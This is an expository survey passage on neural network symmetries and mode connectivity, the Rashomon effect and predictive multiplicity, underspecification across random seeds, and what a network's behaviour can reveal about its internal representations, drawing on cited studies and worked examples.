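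Li and Shen began with pairs of independently trained models with the same architecture. They first chose the order of neurons and attention heads that matched the two models' weights as closely as possible. They then used gradient descent to choose continuous symmetry transformations of both models that would reduce the loss at random points on the line between them. These transformations leave each model's function unchanged, so each model moves only within its own fiber. The barrier is the highest loss found on the line minus the average loss of the two models.

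| Models | No matching | Weight matching only | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, an image classifier | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Matching by closeness alone hardly helped, and it made three of these four barriers slightly higher. The low barriers appeared only after the search used the loss itself. So the two models in each pair have equivalent versions with only a low barrier on the straight line between them, but such versions can be hard to find. Without the symmetries inside attention heads, the barrier for Pythia 160M rose from 0.18 to 0.37.

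Even a low barrier means that predictions get somewhat worse along the path. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.23 means that the model at the worst point gives the correct next token a probability about 21% lower, in geometric mean, than the endpoints do. ViT-Large kept its ImageNet accuracy above 69% along the whole path. The endpoints still compute different functions, so the path lies in a low-loss set that contains parts of many fibers.

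*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight paths between transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input through only some of their parts. After matching, the paths appeared in every configuration, with 2 to 16 experts, but were less pronounced when only the last layer had experts. The networks were fine-tuned from pretrained transformers, which probably made them easier to match than models trained entirely separately.

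Size alone does not determine whether matching succeeds. In Li and Shen's experiments, the barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. They suggest that training data, initialization and the course of training may explain the difference. Their search covers only the symmetries they wrote down, so a high barrier could mean that no straight low-loss path exists or that the search missed it.

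## Do equally accurate networks make the same predictions?

Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 test items right can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 of them. They agree on every item if they give the same wrong answers to the same 100 items, and they disagree on 200 if they never get the same item wrong. On yes/no items, two classifiers that share k mistakes disagree on 200 − 2k items, so if their mistakes were independent, they would share about 10 and disagree on about 180.

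For yes/no items, there are about 6.4 × 10^139 prediction lists with this score, one for each way to choose the 100 mistakes. With ten classes, each mistake can be any of nine wrong answers, so there are about 1.7 × 10^235 lists. Researchers have to train networks repeatedly and compare their answers to learn how many of these lists trained networks actually produce.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians knew the problem from much simpler models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the "Rashomon Effect", after a Japanese film in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. His main example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. The five can be chosen in about 140,000 ways, and often many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a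 small neural network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type whose loss is within a stated margin ε of the best. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes the formal definition to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019). If we count weight settings as models, the Rashomon set is the approximate fiber over the lowest loss. If we count functions instead, all rescaled and reordered copies of a network are one model.

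*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of disagreement also varies considerably with the performance measure that defines the Rashomon set. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), researchers can now list or represent whole Rashomon sets for some simple models, including decision trees. For neural networks, they can only sample these sets, usually by retraining.

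### Same score or same function?

The term "Rashomon effect" now covers two situations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) apply it to agents that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally. Breiman's definition requires only similar error rates, so the models he describes may also make different predictions.

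In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, 3) both score 50% on the earlier two-item test but give opposite answers on both items.

Two networks compute different functions if they disagree on even one input, so agreement on a whole test set doesn't prove that they compute the same function. Whether networks that compute the same function also work the same way internally is a separate question.

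### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions among models that perform almost equally well. They start from a baseline classifier and consider all competitors whose training error exceeds the baseline's by at most ε. They then define two measures:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline.
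- Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline.

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, and it can be larger because different competitors can change the predictions for different items. In an example from the paper, 100 items form four groups of 25 at the corners of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative. A straight line can classify at most three corners correctly, and there are four ways to do so, each misclassifying a different corner. Any two of these classifiers disagree on two corners, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every item's prediction changes under at least one competing classifier, so the ambiguity is 100%.

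Accuracy does limit discrepancy. Two classifiers can disagree on an item only if at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined number of errors. If the baseline has error rate R, this gives

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε.

The square reaches this limit, with R = 25% and ε = 0. Ambiguity, which adds up disagreements with many competitors, has no such limit.

Marx and colleagues then measured both quantities on records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS data set, where the task is to predict rearrest. Their method searches all linear classifiers rather than a sample of them. The baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training data. Among classifiers whose error was at most one percentage point higher, one disagreed with the baseline on 17% of people, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them.

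When the researchers instead sampled 1,100 classifiers by varying the settings of a standard training method, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Retraining can therefore miss much of the disagreement in a Rashomon set. The full search, however, includes classifiers that ordinary training might never produce, so it measures how many predictions can differ among similarly accurate classifiers but not how often another training run would change them.

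### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data, meaning new data from the same source as the training data. To detect underspecification, they retrained a model several times with small changes, checked that the copies had similar held-out accuracy, and compared them on stress tests, which use inputs of a different kind.

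For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained starting point. They stress-tested the copies on corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

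| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in the copies' stress-test results is the evidence for underspecification, because copies that had learned the same function would all fail in the same way. The lower averages show only that the stress tests are harder. A copy's ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a weak predictor of how well it would do on the corrupted images.

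Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. The error rates rose too, and disagreement stayed at about two-thirds of the error rate for ResNet-50 and about half for BiT. The spread in accuracy among copies is stronger evidence that they differ more on ObjectNet. On ImageNet, the spread was about what randomly distributed errors would produce (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50), but on ObjectNet it was much larger (p = 0.002).

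The team found a similar pattern in ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random initialization before fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Only 287 test images came from that camera, but the difference was still statistically significant in a test that allowed for the small sample (p = 0.007).

### Later measurements on images

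In a much larger retraining study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of data set and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the initial weights of their last layer. The share of test images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

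The 50% figure counts an image even if only one of the 50 copies disagrees. Two randomly chosen copies from the same ultrasound group disagreed on about 10.6% of images. Two copies of the same design, EfficientNetB2, trained on retinal scans disagreed on only 4.7%, although the two groups had almost the same mean accuracy, 88.5% and 88.1%. So accuracy alone does not determine even the average amount of disagreement.

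Some of these networks are "equally accurate" only in a loose sense. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and under the study's criterion, error rates as far apart as 7.1% and 17.9% counted as statistically indistinguishable. A statistical test that compares networks image by image found more differences. For one design on abdominal scans, it distinguished all but 12% of the other copies from the best one. That comparison probably exaggerates the differences, because the researchers chose the best copy after seeing the scores. But some of the disagreement in the study may still reflect real differences in accuracy.

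*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares sources of randomness in training. Ambiguity reached about 50% among networks of similar accuracy, and the initial weights were the main cause. Networks that differed only in the order of the training data, or only in which neurons were temporarily switched off during training, were more accurate on average and disagreed less.

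### Language models

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five random seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The table compares the average disagreement between two models trained with different seeds to the disagreement expected if their errors were independent and to the maximum possible given the mean accuracy.

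| Task | Mean accuracy | Measured disagreement | If errors were independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 94.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 5.2% | 25.4% | 29.9% |
| MultiRC | 79.0% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| COPA | 73.2% | 32.4% | 39.2% | 53.6% |
| WiC | 68.4% | 20.9% | 43.2% | 63.2% |

On BoolQ, accuracy hardly varied between seeds, yet about one answer in 19 changed, so differences in accuracy explain little of the disagreement. On COPA, the mistakes were nearly independent between seeds, but accuracy also varied considerably, which accounts for part of the disagreement. The published figures for CB and MRPC are inconsistent. On CB, for example, a mean accuracy of 98.8% allows at most 2.4% disagreement, but the paper's consistency score implies 8.4%.

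Seeds can also affect a language model's behaviour outside the task it trains on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness on a safety test with one seed and 0.82 with another. The experiment resembles the earlier stress tests, but its runs were not selected for equal accuracy.

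Average scores often look more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) ran grammar tests under 3,264 conditions on language models trained with three seeds. The median gap between the highest and lowest learning scores was 0.020, but the gap was at least 0.160 in a tenth of conditions. The models in both studies could still disagree on individual items, because different answers can average to nearly the same score, as on BoolQ.

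### Do better models disagree less?

The bound on discrepancy guarantees that very accurate models agree on nearly all test items. For example, two models with 99.9% accuracy can disagree on at most 0.2% of them. Lockfisch and colleagues also cite Jiang and colleagues (2021), who found that the disagreement rate between independently trained networks roughly equals their error rate if their combined probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities match how often the predictions are right. This fits the ultrasound networks, which had 10.6% disagreement and 11.5% error, but not the retinal networks, which had 4.7% disagreement and 11.9% error.

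Copies of a larger network agreed more often when the larger network was also more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared EfficientNetB0, which has 5.3 million weights, with EfficientNetB4, which has 19.5 million. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, accuracy and agreement hardly changed, but 5.2% of images switched between full agreement and some disagreement. In the earlier experiments, BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 and its copies disagreed less, but their accuracy varied more when the contrast was altered.

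The evidence that more data increases agreement between seeds is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between a task's training set size and agreement. With only 13 tasks, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. Varying the amount of data within one task would be a better test.

For averaging, there is an exact result. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, define the disagreement D between two models with numerical outputs as the mean squared difference between their predictions. They use the identity

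error of the average = average of the two errors − D/4,

where "error" means mean squared error. If two models each have error 0.050 and their average has error 0.049, then D = 0.004, a typical difference of about 0.06 between their outputs. Models that disagree a lot must therefore gain a lot from averaging, and if averaging barely helps, they already nearly agree.

Eaton and colleagues use this to bound disagreement between neural networks. Placing two networks of size n side by side and averaging their outputs gives a network of size 2n, so the average cannot have a lower error than the best network of that size. If Rₙ is the lowest error at size n, and both networks come within τ of it, then

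D ≤ 4(Rₙ − R₂ₙ + τ).

The lowest error a network can reach can't keep falling by a large amount each time the network's size doubles, because error can't go below zero. At some sizes, well-trained networks must therefore make nearly the same predictions, even if their weights are very different and those predictions are poor.

The theorem assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, including the best architecture, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. It also covers only data from the same source as the training data, so networks may still disagree on stress tests. Small numerical differences can still change a decision, since probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite yes/no answers.

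Combining networks usually reduces disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues formed groups of ten that answered only when all members agreed. For EfficientNetB2 on abdominal scans, agreement rose from 95.9% between single networks to 97.6% between groups, but on breast ultrasound it fell from 89.4% to 87.0%. The groups also gave no answer for some images. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduced disagreement in other ways, such as correcting outlying labels and reconciling pairs of models, while accuracy remained competitive. These methods add a rule for choosing between predictions when accuracy alone does not decide.

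Agreement can also increase because models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors already agree on at least 81% of items. They therefore measure how far agreement exceeds the level expected from accuracy alone:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

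By this measure, language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern in 2,485 pairs of models tested on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models did so more often. Both studies compare different models, not retrained copies of one model, so they don't show how much a new seed would change a current model's answers.

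## What can behaviour alone reveal about the inside of a network?

Even if we know a network's output for every possible input, we can narrow its weights only to a fiber, the set of all weight settings that compute the same function. By the fiber criterion, we can still answer a question about the inside of the network if the answer is the same for every setting in that fiber.

### The fiber criterion

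Let O be an observation map on a set of candidate networks. A property P assigns a value to each candidate, such as yes, no or a number. O determines P if some rule r computes P(θ) from O(θ) for every candidate θ. By the fiber criterion, such a rule exists exactly when P is constant on every fiber of O.

To prove this, first suppose a rule r exists. Two candidates in the same fiber have the same observation, so r returns the same value for both, and P is constant on the fiber. Conversely, suppose P is constant on every fiber. For each observation y that some candidate produces, let r(y) be the single value P takes on the fiber over y. Then r(O(θ)) = P(θ) for every candidate θ.

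We can therefore show that an observation does not determine a property by finding two candidates that share the observation but differ in the property. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give slope 6, so the function doesn't determine whether a is positive. It does determine whether a and b have the same sign, because they do exactly when the slope is positive.

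Some observations may determine a property that others leave open. If a network scores 100% on the ten-item test described earlier, we know that it got the third item right, and if it scores 0%, we know that it didn't. If it scores 90%, it may or may not have got that item right. Basse and Bojinov distinguish between a quantity that is identifiable at one observation and one that is identifiable everywhere.

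The criterion comes from statistics and economics. Basse and Bojinov credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with coining the word "identifiability" in 1949 to separate errors caused by small samples from limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. Their own definition covers any observation and any target. For functions of a statistical model's parameters, it agrees with the definition used in *On identifiability of parametric statistical models* (Pereira and Paulino, 1994). Sartori Junior and Branco conclude from the 1994 paper that if a parameter is not identifiable, no method of estimating it converges to the true value in all cases, however large the sample. Two networks in the same fiber produce the same data, so any method gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one.

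### Representations and heads

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) applies the criterion to a predictor f = c∘h, where the map h turns an input into a representation and the output head c turns the representation into a prediction. In the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, h produces the 128 activations and c turns them into ten scores. The observation map sends the pair (h, c) to f, so each fiber contains all the permitted pairs that make the same predictions. Sevetlidis ignores differences on sets of inputs with probability zero.

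Even without further assumptions, we can infer something about h from f. If rotating an image changes the prediction, it must also change the representation, because the head c gives equal outputs for equal representations. A single such image refutes the claim that the representation is invariant to rotation. If the prediction stays the same, however, the representation may still have changed in a way that doesn't affect the output of c. Similarly, if the predictions carry information about the background of a photograph, the representation must carry at least as much. Behaviour thus sets a lower limit on the information in a representation, but an upper limit requires some restriction on h and c.

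### Adding information that the head ignores

To show why there is no upper limit, Sevetlidis takes any pair (h, c) and any extra information q(x) about the input, and defines

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

The new head discards q, so c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input, and the new pair lies in the same fiber as the old one. In the digit classifier, q(x) might be the thickness of the pen stroke. The new representation has 129 numbers, so it is less compressed, and it depends on thickness even if the original did not. A probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's representation, can read the thickness directly from it. We therefore cannot determine from predictions alone whether a representation is compressed, whether it depends on stroke thickness, or whether a probe could decode that thickness.

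This argument works only if the new pair is also a candidate. Sevetlidis calls a class of models closed under such additions if adding any permitted q to any pair in the class gives another pair in the class. Many classes are not closed. If every candidate must have exactly 128 hidden neurons, q cannot be added as a 129th number. The network must also be able to compute q from its input, which is impossible if q is the photographer's name and the input is only the pixels.

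Closure guarantees that a property can vary, but properties can also vary in classes that are not closed. For a generic digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, the fiber contains only reordered and rescaled versions of the network. None of these changes affects whether the representation stays exactly the same when the image rotates, so the function determines that property within this class. The function doesn't determine the effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions the representations spread over. If we multiply one neuron's activation by a million and divide its outgoing weights by a million, the function is unchanged, but nearly all the variation now lies along one direction and the effective rank drops to almost 1.

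### Exact examples on images

Sevetlidis carried out the construction on five image data sets. For CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, he trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiling. It classified 93.0% of the test images correctly and represented each image with 512 numbers. He then appended one of the other 39 labelled attributes at a time to this representation and trained linear probes to predict that attribute.

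He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC rose from 0.680 to 1.000 for big lips and from 0.977 to 1.000 for baldness. The average gain was 0.137. Appending a random number or a shuffled copy of the attribute made almost no difference.

On the other four data sets, he appended either a learned code for transformations such as rotation and cropping, or a label for the image's domain (its style or source). The probes then had to predict the transformation or the domain.

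| Data set | Appended information | Classifier accuracy, before and after | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | transformation code | 93.1% | 59.5% | 79.1% |
| STL-10 | transformation code | 76.4% | 57.3% | 70.3% |
| OfficeHome | domain label | 75.6% | 66.7% | 100% |
| PACS | domain label | 92.2% | 94.9% | 100% |

The controls show that these metrics do not all measure the same property. On CIFAR-10, appending random numbers left the probe's accuracy at 59.4% but raised the effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7. Appending the transformation code, which had the same length, raised it only to 20.1. A higher effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the representation contains more information about the image.

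Appending a colour histogram to the CIFAR-10 representation even made it look slightly less sensitive to rotation. The measure divides the change in the representation by its length. Extra numbers can't make the change smaller, so the apparent improvement must come from the greater length.

The examples illustrate that common measures of a representation respond to information that has no effect on predictions. The predictions stay the same by construction, and a probe can unsurprisingly recover a label that someone has just appended. The examples don't show whether ordinary training leaves such unused information behind, or how much. The face attributes and domain labels came from human annotations, so those examples strictly concern only models that receive the annotations as an additional input.

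### The Waterbirds study

For evidence from networks as training leaves them, Sevetlidis used Waterbirds, a data set in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background, water or land, is a nuisance variable that a classifier can use as a shortcut. He started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it with ten random seeds for each of several methods:

- ordinary training, which only rewards correct predictions
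- a bottleneck, which limits what the representation can carry
- a variational information bottleneck, which makes the representation noisy and penalises the information it keeps about the input
- an invariance penalty, which discourages differences between the representations of an image and an altered copy
- supervised contrastive training, which draws images of the same class together

For each seed and method, he chose the version whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to the ordinary network's. The table gives averages over the ten seeds. "Worst group" is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, and "sensitivity" is how much the representation changes when the image is altered.

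| Training | Test accuracy | Worst group | Background probe | Effective rank | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 35.7 | 0.387 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 0.278 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 1.8 | 0.444 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 20.8 | 0.326 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 18.7 | 0.361 |

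Test accuracy varied by only 1.3 percentage points between methods, while effective rank varied almost twentyfold. The measures also did not rise and fall together. The variational bottleneck had the lowest effective rank but the highest sensitivity, so a compressed representation need not be stable. The bottleneck also made the background harder to decode without improving accuracy on the worst group. A sixth method, which trained the network to hide the background, lowered the effective rank by 32 on average but the probe's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

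These networks match in accuracy but compute different functions. The variational bottleneck's average test loss was 0.298, compared with 0.375 for ordinary training, so their predicted probabilities must differ. Someone who saw all the outputs might therefore be able to tell which network had the compressed representation. The study is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine these measures, at least on this data set, but it can't show that the function a network computes doesn't determine them, a claim that depends on the augmentation construction.

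### One-to-one heads

Suppose the head c is one-to-one on all the representations that occur, and the output stays the same when an image x is rotated to g(x). Then c(h(g(x))) = c(h(x)), so h(g(x)) = h(x). Conversely, an unchanged representation always gives an unchanged output. For networks with such a head, the representation therefore does not change under rotation exactly when the predictions do not. Sevetlidis gives this as an example of a property of the representation that we can read from behaviour. We must observe the head's full output, because keeping only the top class would merge many different scores.

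A linear head is one-to-one if its matrix has rank d, where d is the length of the representation. The head of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet can meet this condition because it turns 512 numbers into 1,000 scores, and so can a language model's head that turns 4,096 numbers into 128,000 logits. A head that turns 512 numbers into two scores on Waterbirds has rank at most 2, so at least 510 independent directions in the representation have no effect on the scores.

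*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a more general result for such heads. Suppose two models have representations h and h′ of the same length d and linear heads W and W′ of rank d, and suppose the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions. If the models give the same scores on every input, then there is a single invertible matrix B such that h′(x) = Bh(x) for every input x.

To see why, let L be a left inverse of W′, so that LW′ = I. Such an L exists because W′ has rank d. Multiplying W′h′(x) = Wh(x) by L gives h′(x) = LWh(x), so B = LW. Substituting h′(x) = Bh(x) into the original equation gives W′Bh(x) = Wh(x) for every x. Because the vectors h(x) span the space, W′B = W, and since W has rank d, B must be invertible. If the heads have biases, the two representations can also differ by a constant shift.

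Within this class, the function determines every property of the final representation that no such change of coordinates can alter, such as whether a linear probe can decode a given fact. If a probe works on h(x), applying it to B⁻¹h′(x) gives a linear probe with identical results on the other model. The function doesn't determine distances between representations, effective rank or the role of any individual neuron, because these can all change with B. Augmentation is not a counterexample to the theorem, because a number that the head ignores gives the head a column of zeros, which makes the head's rank lower than the length of the representation.

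*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question about linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between a model's representations of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, if one model has such a pattern, every model with the same next-token probabilities has it too. The pattern is then constant on the fiber, as the criterion requires.

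Separately trained models rarely give exactly the same probabilities. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear alignment, but the guarantee weakens if large differences between representations in some direction barely change the head's scores. Their theorem also covers only the representation that the head takes as input, which earlier layers could compute in different ways.

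### Three remedies

Sevetlidis describes three ways to make a property identifiable when it varies within a fiber: restricting the candidates, fixing a rule that selects one member of each fiber, or observing more.

Requiring a one-to-one head is a restriction, and so is Sussmann's requirement that a tanh network be minimal. Grillo and Montúfar note that his work traced non-identifiability to non-minimal networks. In the two-weight network, allowing only positive values of a removes one branch of the hyperbola. The function then determines the sign of b but not its size.

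A restriction helps only if the actual network satisfies it, and we may be unable to check this from behaviour. Basse and Bojinov call an assumption refutable if some possible observation would contradict it. The assumption that a is positive is irrefutable, because networks with positive a can produce every slope. The assumption that a = b is refutable, because it allows only slopes of 0 or more, so a slope of −6 would contradict it. A slope of 6 is consistent with a = b but doesn't confirm it.

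With a selection rule, we keep all the candidates but report the property of only one member of each fiber. For example, we could choose the weights with the smallest a² + b². For slope 6, (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) are tied, so the rule also needs a tie-breaker, such as choosing the positive pair. The function and the rule together then determine every property of the selected pair. We can use those properties to describe a trained network only if training produces that pair. Sevetlidis suggests that initialization, regularization and early stopping act as selection mechanisms, but his formal rule always picks the same member for a given function, while training with different random seeds may produce different members.

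Observing more makes the fibers smaller. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with two small networks whose units respond randomly. One is recurrent, meaning its units feed signals back to each other, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only forward. For any input, both give the same output probabilities after a fixed delay. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has 0. Integrated information measures how much of its causal structure a system would lose if it were cut into parts.

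He and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of trials needed to establish a claim about a network. They define D as the information per trial that separates the network from the closest network for which the claim is false, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. If D = 0, a procedure that makes the claim at most 5% of the time when it is false also makes it at most 5% of the time when it is true, however many trials it uses. D is 0 for anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs of these two networks. If D is positive, any procedure that is sure to establish the claim eventually, with error probability at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average.

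Recording a single internal unit is enough to distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. Even if the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the evidence should reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, or in about four if all the units are recorded. Determining a property across all candidate networks is harder than telling two known ones apart. If one of four units is unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can still produce the same recordings.

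### Reporting the possible values

If none of these remedies is available, we can still report the set of values the property takes on the fiber, called the identification region. This approach is called partial identification, and it can be informative even when the region contains many values. Basse and Bojinov's example of missing data shows how this works. Suppose a test covers 90% of the cases a network will meet, and the network gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the remaining cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. More testing on the same kinds of cases can't make this range narrower than ten points.

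Reynolds writes the set so that the contribution of the data stays separate from that of the assumptions. The observation determines a fiber, the assumptions determine which of its members remain possible, and the reported set contains the values of the property on those members. For the two-weight network with slope 6, suppose we want to know a:

| Assumptions | Possible values of a |
|---|---|
| None | any number except 0 |
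| Both weights are between −10 and 10 | −10 to −0.6, or 0.6 to 10 |
| The same, and a is positive | 0.6 to 10 |
| The same, and a = b | √6, about 2.45 |

The observation is the same in every row, so all the extra precision comes from the assumptions. If the last assumption is wrong, the single value in the last row may be wrong too, but the wider ranges above it may still be correct.

Reynolds turns this into a protocol for interpreting a system. The investigator first states the observation and the target property, then works out or bounds the property's possible values without additional assumptions. Each added assumption or measurement needs its own justification. The investigator reports a single value only if just one remains. Otherwise, the result may be a set, a probability distribution that depends on a stated method, or a refusal to answer. Reynolds does not claim to have validated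 the theory empirically, and the protocol doesn't prescribe a particular estimation method.

Finding the whole set would be difficult for a large network. Retraining the network many times can show that some values are possible, but it may miss others, just as Marx and colleagues' sample of classifiers missed many of the conflicting predictions that their full search found.

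## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Two networks in one fiber can differ inside, but we can't infer from this how much they can differ or whether training produces such differences. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how much the insides can vary for two-layer networks with no activation function.

### Linear networks

A two-layer linear network maps an input x to a hidden representation h = W₁x and then to the output W₂h = W₂W₁x. As with queries and keys, the function depends only on the product of the two matrices. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, therefore changes the representation from h to Qh but leaves the function unchanged.

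Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), through two hidden neurons. In the simplest solution both weight matrices are the identity, so the two hidden representations are at right angles. In another solution the representations are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), only about 6 degrees apart, and the output layer maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ − 9h₂, 10h₂), which restores the inputs exactly. Both networks compute the same function, although the two inputs look unrelated in the first network's hidden layer and almost identical in the second's.

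Braun and colleagues describe such differences with a representational similarity matrix, a table of the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs. Rotating all the representations together doesn't change the table, but stretching them usually does. They start from all the weight settings that fit a training set as well as possible, and pick out three types by what else each minimises. "Size" here means the sum of the squared entries.

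| Solution type | Also minimises | Similarities between representations |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | size of W₂W₁ | almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | fixed by the training data |

All least-squares solutions have the same product W₂W₁, so they make up one complete fiber of the realization map. The minimum weight-norm solutions lie inside that fiber. In most of its other members, the similarities between the hidden representations of different items can take almost any pattern. Braun and colleagues showed this with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm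 solutions for the same task, items close in the hierarchy have similar representations.

The copying example shows why small solutions leave so little freedom. If W₁ stretches some direction by a factor s, W₂ must shrink it by s, and together they add s² + 1/s² to the total size, which is smallest at s = 1. The smallest solutions therefore only rotate or reflect the inputs, and the two representations always stay at right angles.

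### Which tests can tell the solutions apart?

Adding random noise of variance σ² to the inputs raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the size of W₂W₁. This increase depends only on the product, so it is the same for every network in the fiber. The error on new data is also the same across the fiber. In any network, linear or not, a test that changes only the inputs gives the same result throughout a fiber of the realization map.

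Noise in the weights can distinguish networks that compute the same function. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises in proportion to the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂, apart from a constant. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum. In the copying example, the sum is 4 for the simplest solution and about 184 for the one with nearly parallel representations, so the same small noise raises the second network's expected loss about 46 times as much. Braun and colleagues suggest that a pressure towards robust weights could explain why separate networks, and perhaps brains, often end up with similar representations, which a shared task alone would not explain.

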